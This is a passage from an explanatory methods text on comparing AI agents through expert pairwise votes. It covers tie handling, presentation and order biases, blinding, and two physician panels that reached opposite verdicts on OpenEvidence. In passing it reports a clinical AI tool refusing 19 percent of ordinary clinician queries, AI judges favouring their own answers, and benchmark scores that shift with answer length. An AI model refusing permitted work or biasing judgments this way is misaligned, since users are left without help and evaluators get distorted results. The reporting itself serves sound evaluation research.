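The obvious reading of "neither" is that the two agents are equally good. Dhar's *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option* (1997) found that consumers decline to choose more often when the options are close in attractiveness. Chatbot votes show a similar pattern when whole pairs of models are compared. Lee's *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* found a median tie rate of 11.4 percent among pairs with at least 200 decisive votes on Chatbot Arena, and 21.1 percent among those whose decisive win rate was within ten points of even.

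Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, found that draws depended more on the question than on the models. In 106,000 Chatbot Arena contests, the difference between two models' ratings was almost unrelated to the chance of a draw, except that draws were 4 to 11 percent less likely in the tenth of contests with the largest differences. In a sample of 3,000, draws were 1.37 times as likely on the questions GPT-4.1 labelled easiest and 1.35 times as likely on those it labelled most objective. Both models may give the same correct answer to an easy factual question.

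The two findings can both be true. Half of Lee's 34 pairs had a winner with at least 82 percent of the decisive votes, so many were uneven contests, where ties would be rare. If most of Tang and colleagues' contests were between similar models, closeness varied less and could have less effect on how often voters chose a draw. Their draws, at 30 to 40 percent of votes, also probably include "both are bad" votes, because in Chen and colleagues' data from the same platform, ties were 18.7 percent of votes and "both are bad" another 17.0 percent.

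In the invented study, most of the "neither" answers could have come from one or two easy questions. The group can check this by counting the "neither" answers to each question. If they cluster on easy questions, the agents might still differ on harder ones.

A recorded tie can mean that raters disagreed. In Watts and colleagues' study, three people judged each pair and the majority decided. If one chose the first response, one chose the second and one declared a tie, the researchers recorded a tie.

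A tie between two good answers calls for a different response from a tie between two bad ones. *DR-Arena* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated contest in which an AI examiner sets questions for two research agents and judges their answers. If both answers are good, the examiner asks a harder question next. If both are bad, it goes back to an easier one. It could not choose between these if it recorded both results only as "tie". People planning a second round of questions for P and Q would need the same information.

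### Three ways to count the same votes

With 27 accuracy votes for P, 18 for Q and 15 for "neither", P's win rate depends on how the group counts the "neither" votes.

| Treatment of "neither" (invented study) | Calculation | P's win rate | Distance from one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 27 / 45 | 60% | +0.10 |
| Half a win for each agent | (27 + 7.5) / 60 | 57.5% | +0.075 |
| Counted against P | 27 / 60 | 45% | −0.05 |

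Dropping the ties shows which agent experts preferred when they had a preference. Counting them as half keeps all 60 comparisons in the total and pulls the result towards even. Counting them against P makes sense if the group already uses Q and switching would be expensive, because P then has to be clearly better to justify the switch. P's rate is then 45 percent, but the other 55 percent includes the ties as well as Q's wins. If the group already used P, it would count the ties against Q, and P's rate would be 70 percent. A forced choice would have put P's rate between 45 and 70 percent if the other 45 votes had stayed the same.

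Lee applied the same three treatments to Chatbot Arena. For each one, Lee calculated the 10th-percentile margin (about a tenth of model pairs had a smaller one) and the number of judgments needed for a 90 percent chance of detecting it.

| Treatment of ties | Margin at the 10th percentile | Judgments needed |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 0.133 | 186 |
| Half a vote for each model | 0.105 | 300 |
| Counted against the first model | 0.093 | 385 |

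Lee's general formula gives lower numbers at these margins (about 149, 239 and 304), but in nearly the same proportions. Lee concludes that including ties makes differences harder to detect.

The problem is smaller than the increase from 186 to 300 suggests. The 186 are all decisive votes, and if 21.1 percent of votes were ties, it would take about 236 comparisons to collect them. The formula also treats every vote as a full win or a full loss. Half votes vary less because they fall in the middle, and after correcting for this, the half-vote method needs about 236 comparisons too. In the invented study, counting "neither" as half reduces P's margin from 0.10 to 0.075, but it also reduces the standard error from about 0.073 to 0.055 if the votes are independent, so P's lead is about 1.4 standard errors either way. Counting ties against one side is different, because it tests whether that side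 wins more than half of all comparisons.

In a large ranking, the choice between dropping ties and splitting them may hardly matter. Chen and colleagues rated 129 models by counting ties and "both are bad" votes as half a win for each side. When they dropped these votes instead, the new ratings correlated with the old ones at 0.999. The choice may matter more in a study of two agents, where people usually remember the win rate.

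### What the fifteen answers could conceal

Suppose the group asks the experts what they meant by "neither", and they answer that both outputs were right in 4 comparisons, both were wrong in 6, and they could not tell in the other 5. P still leads by 27 to 18, but the group can now interpret that lead better.

The choice of agent made no difference to accuracy in the 4 comparisons where both outputs were right or the 6 where both were wrong. Those 6 are 10 percent of all comparisons, but the true share with two wrong outputs may be higher, because an expert can also name a winner when both are wrong.

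The five "cannot tell" answers are missing data, because someone with more time or better sources could check them. If Q were more accurate in all five, P's win rate among decisive judgments would fall to 27 out of 50, or 54 percent. If P were more accurate in all five, the rate would rise to 32 out of 50, or 64 percent. P would stay ahead in this sample either way.

Other splits would lead to different conclusions. If both outputs had been right in all 15 comparisons, the case for choosing P over Q would be weaker, because the two agents would often have been equally accurate. If both had been wrong in all 15, each agent would have failed in at least a quarter of comparisons, and the group might reject them both. If the experts could not tell in any of the 15, Q might really have been ahead, because P's win rate after checking could be as low as 45 percent.

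### Adding ties to the Bradley–Terry model

In the Bradley–Terry model, P's chance of beating Q depends only on the two agents' strengths, π_P and π_Q. The model allows only a win or a loss, so an analyst has to drop ties or split them, counting each as half a win for each agent. Dropping them makes P's estimated strength 27 / 18 = 1.5 times Q's. Splitting them makes it 34.5 / 25.5, or about 1.35 times Q's. *Extended Bradley-Terry models* (2010), a set of slides on the method, calls splitting a "crude" alternative to a model that includes ties.

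The statistician Roger Davidson proposed such a model in 1970. It gives each of the three outcomes its own probability:

Probability that P wins = π_P / D

Probability that Q wins = π_Q / D

Probability of a tie = ν√(π_P π_Q) / D

D = π_P + π_Q + ν√(π_P π_Q)

The tie parameter ν (the Greek letter nu) measures how readily raters declare ties. Dividing by D makes the three probabilities add up to 1. If ν is 0, ties never happen and the model is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. For any other value, ties are most likely when the two strengths are equal.

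With two agents, the model can be fitted by hand. The ratio of strengths is the ratio of wins, 27 / 18 = 1.5, and the tie parameter is

ν = 15 / √(27 × 18) ≈ 0.68

To check this, let π_P = 0.6 and π_Q = 0.4. The tie term is then 0.68 × √0.24 ≈ 0.33, and D is about 1.33. The probabilities are 0.45 for P, 0.30 for Q and 0.25 for a tie, and multiplying them by 60 gives the original counts of 27, 18 and 15. With only two agents, the model can reproduce any set of counts above zero, so this perfect fit is not evidence for it. The model becomes more useful with three or more agents, when a single value of ν has to account for the ties in every pairing.

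The model also assumes that offering a tie option doesn't change the ratio of wins. It therefore predicts that P would get 60 percent of the votes if the experts had to choose. The consumer studies by Dhar and Simonson and by Nowlis and colleagues give reason to doubt this, because participants' relative preferences changed when they had to choose. Finding out how the experts would vote in a forced choice therefore requires running one.

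### Why a model of ties misreads "both bad"

In Davidson's model, ties are more likely the closer the two agents are in strength. "Both bad" is a judgment about how good the outputs are, not how close they are. Suppose an expert would rate two outputs 9 and 7 out of 10, and needs at least a 5 to accept one. The expert votes for the first. If the ratings were 4 and 2, the expert would reject both. An analyst who records that rejection as a tie treats it as evidence that the outputs were about equally good, even though the gap is still two points.

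Votes from Chatbot Arena fit this distinction. Chen and colleagues divided pairs of models into three groups by average strength. "Both are bad" made up 20.4 percent of votes in the weakest group and 14.5 percent in the strongest. For the same pairs of models in 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 percentage points a month, while the share of decisive votes fell by 1.96 points and that of ties rose by only 0.05.

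If an analyst combined ties with "neither" answers and fitted Davidson's model separately to each month, the tie parameter would rise. Voters would seem to find the models harder to tell apart, when in fact they had become more likely to reject both.

In the invented study, the tie parameter of 0.68 is calculated from all 15 "neither" answers. Only 4 of them meant that both outputs were right, and using those alone gives 4 / √(27 × 18) ≈ 0.18. Most of the 0.68 came from shared failures and missing verdicts. The group could report the counts of each separately and use the tie parameter only for real ties.

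### Choosing a format for a small panel

Chen and colleagues recommend asking for a forced choice and a separate judgment of acceptability in every comparison. An expert who thinks both outputs are wrong can then say so and still indicate which is less wrong. For accuracy, the group could ask whether each output is right, wrong or impossible to judge, and then which is more accurate. That would increase the number of answers on accuracy from 60 to 180.

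In *SAM Audio* (2025), which reports on people's ratings of audio, raters agreed more when they both scored the two outputs and stated a preference than when they did only one of these, but each comparison took about two minutes instead of one. The relative increase in time should be smaller for research reports, where reading and checking take up most of the time. Raters also gave an output lower scores when it appeared next to a better one, so a judgment that P is unacceptable may partly reflect how good Q is.

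The response format can differ by criterion. Experts need a "cannot tell" option on accuracy, because a forced guess about a fact can look like knowledge. They may also need it on transparency if they can't open the sources. For experience, they can usually say which output took less effort to read, so a forced choice loses less information. A tie option would still show how many noticed no difference.

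Before anyone votes, the group also has to decide how to count each answer. Otherwise it could choose between 45, 57.5 and 60 percent after seeing which agent each figure favours. If it publishes the number of votes for every option, readers who disagree with its method can recalculate the result.

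## Presenting the two outputs fairly

Once the group has settled its questions and answer options, it has to decide what the experts will see. How an answer appears on screen can affect whether people vote for it, even when the words are the same. In *Worth the Wait*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied votes from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots. To save money, the site sometimes answered a repeated prompt with a stored answer from the same model. It chose at random whether to show a stored answer, which typically appeared in 0.3 seconds, or a new one, which the model wrote out on screen over about four seconds. Visitors preferred the stored answer in only 22 percent of the 474 decisive votes between a stored answer and a new one.

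The stored answers were not worse. Each of 265 texts received decisive votes both from visitors who watched it being written and from others who saw it appear at once. On average, a text won 57 percent of the votes from those who watched it being written and 29 percent from the others. Visitors also called the same text incorrect more often when it appeared at once. Many of the prompts were short questions, such as what the capital of France is, but the gap was no smaller for long answers.

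### What to show

A study can avoid this problem by letting both agents finish, then showing their outputs at the same time and in the same way. This also hides how long each agent took, which matters to users but may not affect their votes. Among answers that compar:IA wrote out on screen, slower ones won about as often as faster ones. But each doubling of the first wait made visitors 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask a second question. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), people who talked to virtual characters judged slower ones less competent, perhaps because a silence is more awkward in conversation. If one research agent takes three minutes and the other twenty, the group can collect votes on quality first, then reveal the times and ask whether the better report was worth the wait. In a live comparison,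 it can log the times and check whether an agent wins more often when it finishes first.

Experts also need the citations to check claims, and they may need the agent's steps to judge transparency, but a full transcript can be too much to read. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) evaluates coding agents on their transcripts. It describes judging these by hand as exhausting and error-prone, and mostly uses AI judges instead. A short list of the searches each agent ran and the sources it opened, extracted by software in one format, would be easier for a panel to read. The group can record who opens the list, because experts who ignore it are judging only the final report.

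### Hiding which agent is which

Morabito and colleagues' experiment showed that a description can change how people rate a model. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) reports that false model names shifted AI judges' preferences by up to 50 percentage points. The name "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them, whichever model had written the text.

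Removing the names may not be enough to hide which tool produced an output. Jung and colleagues also cleaned up the web addresses of the sites in their study, because an address can identify the tool that built a site. Writing style is harder to hide. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight AI judges of medical answers favoured their own answers by an average of 1.24 places in a ranking with the names hidden. Revealing the names changed this by less than a tenth of a place. The judges may have recognized their own style, or preferred it without recognizing it.

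An expert who uses P every week might recognize its headings or stock phrases. To check, the group can ask the experts which output came from which agent once they have cast all their votes. Random guesses would be right about 30 times in 60, so more than 37 correct guesses would suggest that the blinding had failed. This threshold is rough, because an expert who recognizes an agent once will probably recognize it again. Some experts may also assume that the output they preferred came from the agent with the better reputation. Comparing the votes of experts who guessed correctly with those of the others gives some idea of whether recognition affected the votes.

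### Left or right

Raters may favour the left-hand output because they read it first, or the right-hand one because they remember it better. This bias seems small when people compare both outputs carefully. Watts and colleagues repeated 10 percent of their comparisons with the answers swapped, and on average people gave the same verdict more than 90 percent of the time. On compar:IA, the left-hand answer won 50 percent of decisive votes on repeated prompts when both answers were new.

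Position matters more if people can accept the first output without looking at the second. Copilot Arena offers programmers two code completions. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) uses only cases where the programmer accepted the second completion, because someone who accepted the first may never have looked at the other. This removes many careless votes, but it also removes the votes of everyone who compared both completions and preferred the first.

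In the invented study, the group can balance the sides exactly by pairing the twelve experts. One expert in each pair gets a random sequence of sides for the five questions, with P on the left two or three times, and the other gets the same sequence with the sides swapped. P is then on the left in 30 of the 60 comparisons, and in six of the twelve for each question. If P wins much more often on one side, position is influencing the votes. Changing sides also makes it harder for an expert who notices an error in P's answer to mark P down for it on the next question.

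### The order in which people use the agents

When people use the agents themselves, the order in which they try them can affect their preference far more than which output appears on the left or right. *ArticulatePro* (Tabalba, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared two versions of a voice assistant that draws charts of climate data. Arti drew charts without being asked when it detected that people had noticed something in the data, while Marti waited for a request. Twelve pairs of people spent 30 minutes with each assistant, on a different task each time. Six pairs started with Arti and six with Marti, and at the end each person individually chose a favourite.

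| | Preferred Arti | Preferred Marti | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used Arti first | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Used Marti first | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Total | 9 | 15 | 24 |

Of the 24 people, 21 chose the assistant they had used second. Everyone who started with Arti chose Marti, and nine of the twelve who started with Marti chose Arti. The total of 15 to 9 suggests a modest preference for Marti, but it doesn't show this pattern.

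A formula that Podivilov and colleagues use to check AI judges separates the two effects. Let s be the second assistant's share of the votes minus the first's. Then s = (12 − 0) / 12 = 1 when Marti came second, and s = (9 − 3) / 12 = 0.5 when Arti came second.

Marti's advantage = (1 − 0.5) / 2 = 0.25

Advantage of coming second = (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75

The order therefore mattered three times as much as the choice of assistant. If 4 people had started with Arti and 20 with Marti, and each group had voted in the same proportions, Arti would have won 15 to 9.

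The two people in a pair shared a session, so their votes are not independent. But the order effect is still hard to explain by chance when pairs, rather than people, are counted. Someone chose Arti in at least five of the six pairs that started with Marti, and in none of the six that started with Arti. By Fisher's exact test, a split this uneven would occur by chance at most about 1.5 percent of the time.

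Tabalba and colleagues suggest that Arti overwhelmed people who were still learning the system, while those who had practised with Marti could cope with the extra charts. If so, beginners may prefer Marti and experienced users Arti, and the total of 15 to 9 describes neither group. People may also just prefer whichever system they use after some practice. The study can't distinguish these explanations. People made an average of about 32 discoveries in a session with Arti and 16 with Marti, and the order in which they used the two had no significant effect on how many they made.

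### What counterbalancing does

Tabalba and colleagues counterbalanced their study by having half the participants use one assistant first and half use the other first, so neither assistant always had the advantage of coming second. Each person's judgment still depends on the order, though, and these effects cancel in the average only if they are equally large in both directions.

Ho and Min (2025), in *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs*, set out this condition formally. Suppose people rate each agent straight after using it, and P's true lead over Q is τ. Among the ratings of whichever agent came second, P's lead is

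τ₂ = τ + C(Q→P) − C(P→Q)

where C(Q→P) is the effect of having used Q on the rating of P, and C(P→Q) is the reverse. These are called carryover effects. If the two are equal, they cancel.

Suppose half the people use agent P first and half use agent Q first, and each agent would score 6 out of 10 from someone who used only that agent. If coming second adds one point to either agent's score, both average 6.5 and the comparison is fair. If it adds one point to P's score but three to Q's, P averages 6.5 and Q averages 7.5, so Q appears better although the agents are equally good.

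Ho and Min discuss several remedies:

- **Analyze only the first ratings.** Nobody has used the other agent yet, so there is no carryover. But this discards half the data and compares ratings from different people. It also requires a rating after the first agent, since people can't state a preference until they have used both.
- **Compare the first and second ratings.** If P's lead changes a lot, carryover may be the reason. In a small study, chance could produce such a change or hide a real one.
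- **Leave a gap between the agents.** Fatigue and irritation may fade, but people won't forget how to do the task.

Testing each measure for an order effect is also worthwhile, as in *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (2025). Most of its measures showed no effect, but perceived workload showed one (p = 0.041). One such result among many tests could be due to chance. Publishing the results for each order, as in the table for Arti and Marti, lets readers judge whether order mattered.

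Agent studies often have to balance other orders too. *When Should Users Check* (2025) varied the order of the tasks and of the two conditions, as well as the point at which the agent made a planted error. Carryover is probably weaker when experts read two finished reports side by side, because they can go back and forth between them, but the order of the questions should still vary.

### Formatting

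*MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how formatting relates to clinicians' choices. On the study's website, clinicians ask their own medical questions and compare answers from two unnamed models. By November 2025, clinicians had submitted 1,571 preferences among 12 models. Like Miroyan and colleagues, the researchers added features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry model, in this case five style features. The table gives the coefficient γ for each feature, and the last column converts it into the chance that an answer with one standard deviation more of that feature would beat an otherwise evenly matched answer.

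| Feature | Coefficient γ | 95% interval | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 0.631 | 0.297 to 1.008 | 65% |
| Lists | −0.399 | −0.751 to −0.053 | 40% |
| Length | 0.118 | −0.073 to 0.322 | 53% |
| Citations | 0.113 | −0.096 to 0.316 | 53% |
| Headers | 0.085 | −0.057 to 0.219 | 52% |

Only bold text and lists had statistically significant effects. The two effects had opposite signs, which is surprising and may partly result from how the researchers counted these features. They counted an asterisk followed by a space as a list item, but bold text in the models' markup also ends in asterisks, often followed by a space. The count also missed numbered lists.

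The model adjusts for style by subtracting the estimated effect of style from the log-odds of winning. Suppose P wins 60 percent of decisive votes, a log-odds of 0.41, and its outputs have half a standard deviation more bold text than Q's. With the clinicians' coefficient, bold text accounts for 0.5 × 0.631 = 0.32 of the 0.41. The remaining 0.09 corresponds to a win rate of about 52 percent, so most of P's lead would disappear.

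The adjustment made less difference in Wu and colleagues' ranking, where ratings with and without it correlated at 0.96. Still, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking dropped from first to third, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 50 points.

A study of two agents can't rely on this method, because if P always uses more bold text than Q by the same amount, the data can't show whether experts prefer P or bold text. The group could instead use software to put both reports in one typeface, with the same style of headings and no bold text. This removes a distraction when experts judge accuracy, but it also removes part of what they should judge for experience, because good formatting makes a report easier to use. The group can have experts judge experience on the original layout and show some of them the plain version to see how much the votes change.

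### Length

Longer answers often win, but it is unclear how much of this is bias. In Watts and colleagues' study, people slightly favoured the longer answer, and this preference grew with the difference in length, up to about 100 words. The answers the clinicians preferred had a median length of 4,386 characters, compared with 3,804 for the others, but length had no significant effect once the model included the other features.

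Wu and colleagues conclude that answer length does not meaningfully affect how clinicians perceive quality, but their results don't rule out a meaningful effect. The interval for length includes an effect large enough to raise a win rate from 50 to 58 percent. Their statistical model also estimates a separate strength for each AI model. If one AI model wins because its answers are always longer and more complete, that advantage can be counted as part of its strength instead of as an effect of length.

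*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) argues for adjusting scores to account for answer length. In the original AlpacaEval, an AI judge compared models' answers, and telling a model to write more or less could change its score considerably. Adjusting for length made the scores harder to manipulate in this way.

Adjusting for length can be unfair because longer answers can also be better. Suppose P's report on a drug has 300 more words than Q's. An adjustment rightly removes P's advantage if those words repeat the introduction, but if they warn about patients with kidney disease, it penalizes P for including something doctors need. No adjustment based on length alone can distinguish these cases, because the word count is the same in both. Clinicians gave reasons for 153 of their preferences, citing depth and detail for about a third and accuracy for only about a fifth.

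Someone therefore has to check what the extra words contain. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses legal tasks with expert-written checklists that award points for what an answer should contain and deduct them for irrelevant material. A similar checklist for each question would show whether the longer report covers more of what matters, but it should not replace the vote. When lawyers in the study judged answers written at three levels of quality, their side-by-side choices reproduced the intended order much better than their checklist scores did (average rank correlations of 0.91 and 0.15).

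A more direct test is to cut the repetition from a few long reports without removing any claims, then show some experts the short versions and others the originals. If the long versions win more often, the experts are rewarding padding. If the group adjusts for length statistically, it should publish the unadjusted result too.

### A minimum reading time

An expert who skims will notice bold text and length before noticing a wrong dose. The clinicians in Wu and colleagues' study took a median of 55 seconds to evaluate a pair of answers. Two answers of typical length total roughly 1,350 words, which would take more than five minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Most of the clinicians probably didn't read both answers in full, though some may have read while the answers were still appearing, and an expert who knows the subject can go straight to the important sentence.

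The group can set a minimum reading time based on the number of words, and require experts to scroll through both reports before voting. Jung and colleagues similarly made participants view each web page in full. Neither rule guarantees attention, since an expert can leave the page open or scroll through it without reading. A minimum that is too long may annoy the experts who know the subject best.

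Careless votes are also hard to identify afterwards. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) points out that they often look like sincere votes between two answers of similar quality. It suggests asking for written reasons, which may discourage people from voting without reading. The group can also record the time spent on each report and compare fast votes with slow ones. If it plans to exclude very fast votes, it has to set the cutoff before seeing which agent benefits.

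### When blinding conflicts with transparency

Experts need to judge some of the same features that reveal which agent produced an output. Suppose Q links every sentence to a passage and lists its searches, while P puts a few references at the end. An expert who has used Q will recognize it immediately. Removing the links and the list would restore the blinding, but would also remove Q's transparency and make its claims harder to check.

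Software can convert both agents' citations to the same numbering and typeface while keeping every link, so that experts see what each agent cited without seeing its usual design. Experts can still see that one agent cites every sentence and the other doesn't.

The group can measure what remains by randomly assigning experts to reports with or without citations and steps, much as Feng and colleagues gave one group of physicians text alone and another text with citations. All the experts judge accuracy and experience, but only those who see the full version can judge transparency. Each expert should see only one version, because someone who has read Q's full reports may recognize its style in the stripped ones.

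Suppose the group repeats the invented study with six experts seeing the outputs without citations and six seeing them with citations. P wins on accuracy 16 votes to 6 without citations, but loses 12 to 11 with them. Q's links may have helped experts confirm its claims, or experts may have recognized Q and favoured it. Asking them to guess the agents would help separate these explanations. But P's win rate differs by 25 percentage points between the versions, and with so few votes that could be due to chance. Splitting the panel also leaves 30 comparisons on transparency instead of 60. A panel of twelve may therefore do better to keep the citations, put them in a common format and report how many experts recognized the agents.

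## Choosing expert raters: two physician panels that disagreed

The result of a comparison depends on who judges the outputs, however fairly the study presents them. In June 2026, two research groups published studies in which physicians compared OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians that searches the medical literature, with general-purpose models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Neither panel knew which system had written which answer. One panel rated the general-purpose models higher, and the other preferred OpenEvidence.

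### What expertise adds

Experts are most useful for noticing what an answer leaves out. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on cases based on real requests from primary care doctors to specialists. More than 80 percent of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an important test. An incomplete answer can read as smoothly as a complete one, so raters notice an omission only if they know what the answer should include.

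Experts also know which advice is worth following. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) quotes Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician who likes OpenEvidence but says that following all its recommendations for every patient would be "a huge waste of resources". Laypeople might prefer the answer that lists the most tests more often than doctors would, since doctors have to order them.

This knowledge is often limited to one field. Wu and colleagues also had 101 generalist physicians write plans for the specialist cases. Those who used an AI model did better than those who did not, but scored below the leading models alone. They often left out good recommendations the model had made. Doctors who overlook good specialist advice when writing a plan may also overlook it when comparing two answers.

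Even expert raters may not check the answers. The physicians in Feng and colleagues' study took a median of about two minutes to compare two answers on five criteria, which left little time to look anything up.

### Twelve clinicians who preferred general-purpose models

The study that favoured general-purpose models came from NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York. Its first version involved no physicians. Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, tested OpenEvidence and a similar tool, UpToDate Expert AI, on 500 exam questions from MedQA and 500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of health questions with scoring checklists. OpenAI created HealthBench, an OpenAI model graded the answers, and OpenAI's GPT-5 came first on both tests. GPT-5 scored 97.0 percent on HealthBench, compared with 74.3 percent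 for OpenEvidence.

*Nature Medicine* published the final version in June 2026, along with a *Peer Review File* of the reviewers' reports and the researchers' replies. One reviewer objected that OpenAI had supplied the benchmark, the grader and a top-scoring model, and that the models might have seen both public tests in training. The reviewer also criticized the lack of blinded evaluation by physicians. The researchers replaced the single grader with three models from different companies and added a physician panel, which they came to treat as their main evidence.

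For the panel, the researchers sampled 100 queries that clinicians had typed into NYU Langone's private version of GPT. They gave these queries to three general-purpose models, the two clinical tools and Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results. Twelve US clinicians scored the answers from 1 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. Three clinicians scored each answer, for a total of 1,800 ratings. The clinicians could also leave notes, and the researchers sorted 101 notes on low-scoring answers by type of error. A note could count under more than one type.

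| System | Average score | Factual error | Incomplete | Missing safety information | Disorganized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 | 7 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 | 4 | 15 | 12 | 13 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 1 |

OpenEvidence's main problem seems to have been how it presented information and what it left out, rather than factual errors. It averaged only 2.84 for clarity, compared with about 3.37 across the other three criteria if the overall score is a simple average of all four. The researchers described its correctness as comparable to that of other systems, and factual errors came up in the notes about as often for OpenEvidence as for GPT-5.2 and Claude. The notes are weak evidence, because leaving one was optional and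 the researchers chose the categories after reading them. UpToDate's problem was that it refused to answer 19 percent of the queries. No system produced significantly more harmful content than the others.

All twelve clinicians ranked the general-purpose models above the clinical tools, but they agreed much less about individual answers. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa adjusts for chance agreement, was between 0.10 and 0.20. Two raters' scores were within one point of each other in 89 to 95 percent of cases, which is easy when most scores are 3 or 4. Averaging over many answers evens out individual disagreements but not a shared liking for clear prose, so the clinicians' agreement on the ranking doesn't prove that it reflects medical quality.

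### 149 physicians who preferred OpenEvidence

Feng and colleagues used 620 questions that physicians had submitted to OpenEvidence between June 7 and 14, 2026, lightly reworded by an AI model to remove identifying details. The panel's 149 physicians each saw questions from their own specialty. For each question, they compared answers from two systems chosen at random from four: OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They made 1,156 comparisons on a five-point scale. About two thirds of the physicians saw only the text of the answers, and the rest also saw the citations.

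The table shows OpenEvidence's win difference against the general-purpose models, in percentage points. The last two columns combine physicians who saw citations with those who did not.

| Question put to physicians | Text only | With citations | OpenEvidence users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Which response is more factually accurate?" | +24.7 | +35.7 | +33.8 | +22.6 |
| "Which response is more useful for providing high-quality clinical care?" | +29.6 | +46.2 | +41.2 | +28.7 |
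| "Which response is supported by more authoritative source material?" | +38.8 | +59.3 | +46.7 | +44.3 |
| "Which answer is easier to verify?" | +26.2 | +59.7 | +40.6 | +33.7 |
| "Which response more completely addresses the question?" | +30.9 | +51.6 | +44.3 | +30.6 |

The text-only results were the study's main analysis, and all five leads were statistically significant. On accuracy, Claude and Gemini scored close to zero (−1.5 and −2.1), while GPT-5.5 did worst (−21.1). When physicians compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, they rated OpenEvidence more accurate 45.0 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 more accurate 14.7 percent of the time, and the remaining 40 percent or so were ties. When the researchers counted only answers rated "much better" as wins, OpenEvidence's overall lead on accuracy fell to 9.6 points.

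OpenEvidence's largest lead among the text-only physicians, on source quality, is also the hardest to interpret, because they could not see the citations. Some answers named a guideline in the text, which gave these physicians some basis for judging, but a halo effect could also have produced much of the lead. The physicians who saw citations had a better basis for judging, and they favoured OpenEvidence even more. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) separately checked 4,979 OpenEvidence citations and confirmed none as fabricated, but they did not test whether the sources supported OpenEvidence's claims.

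Answer length explains only part of the result. OpenEvidence led on accuracy by 35.9 points when its answer was longer and by 17.2 points when it was shorter. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83 percent of its comparisons, and in those it trailed by 23.2 points on accuracy. When its answer was longer, it was about even (+2.1). Its short answers may therefore be a large part of why it ranked last.

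When two physicians judged the same pair of answers, their ratings were within one step of each other on a five-point scale 74 to 77 percent of the time, depending on the criterion. Random ratings would be that close 52 percent of the time, since 13 of the 25 possible combinations are. Weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, ranged from 0.23 to 0.38 on four of the criteria. The researchers call this moderate to high, but by a common convention values between 0.21 and 0.40 are only "fair". On verifiability, kappa was 0.09, possibly because most of the physicians had no citations to check.

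### Who joined the second panel

Fifty-two percent of the panel had OpenEvidence accounts. Their preference for OpenEvidence on accuracy was about one and a half times as large as that of physicians who had never had an account. The users may have recognized its style, or they may have signed up because they liked that kind of answer. But the non-users also preferred it on all five criteria, so familiarity can't explain the whole lead.

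OpenEvidence recruited the panel by emailing 12,000 physicians from a commercial database. Of these, 214 responded and 149 completed the study, or 1.2 percent of those contacted. The rate was 1.6 percent among users and 1.0 percent among non-users. A low response rate biases a result only if the people who respond judge answers differently from those who don't. There is no way to know whether that happened here, but physicians who agree to compare AI answers may be unusually interested in such tools. Blinding doesn't solve this, because it doesn't change who volunteers.

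One result suggests that recruitment was not the main cause. When Feng and colleagues gave the same text-only answers to three AI judges, the judges' choices of the best system generally matched the physicians'. The AI judges were not volunteers, so self-selection could not have biased their choices. They may still share some of the physicians' biases, such as a preference for longer answers.

### The two studies side by side

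| | Vishwanath and colleagues (final version) | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 100 queries to NYU Langone's private GPT | 620 queries to OpenEvidence |
| General-purpose models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| OpenEvidence version | February 2026, through its website | June 2026, through an API (a direct software connection) |
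| Rating format | Each answer scored alone from 1 to 4 | Two answers compared on a five-point scale |
| Criteria | Correctness, completeness, safety, clarity | Accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability, completeness |
| Panel | 12 clinicians, with no known matching by specialty | 149 physicians in 36 states, matched by specialty |
| Recruitment | One institution, according to Feng and colleagues | Email from OpenEvidence to 12,000 physicians |
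| Funding | US National Cancer Institute, W. M. Keck Foundation, South Korean government | OpenEvidence collected the data and paid the physicians |
| Declared interests | Senior author consults for Google | No author affiliated with OpenEvidence |
| Physicians preferred | General-purpose models | OpenEvidence |

The funding and interests in the first column come from the December 2025 version of the study.

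### What each side says about the other

OpenEvidence attacked the NYU study soon after it appeared. Kucharski quotes three of OpenEvidence's objections in *Benchmark bickering*. The company argued that general-purpose models had already been exposed to the public test questions and answers, and that HealthBench rewards arbitrary style choices. In one example, OpenEvidence lost 20 percent for not using a particular email header. The company also complained that the researchers had added the physician panel only after reviewers criticized the first two tests.

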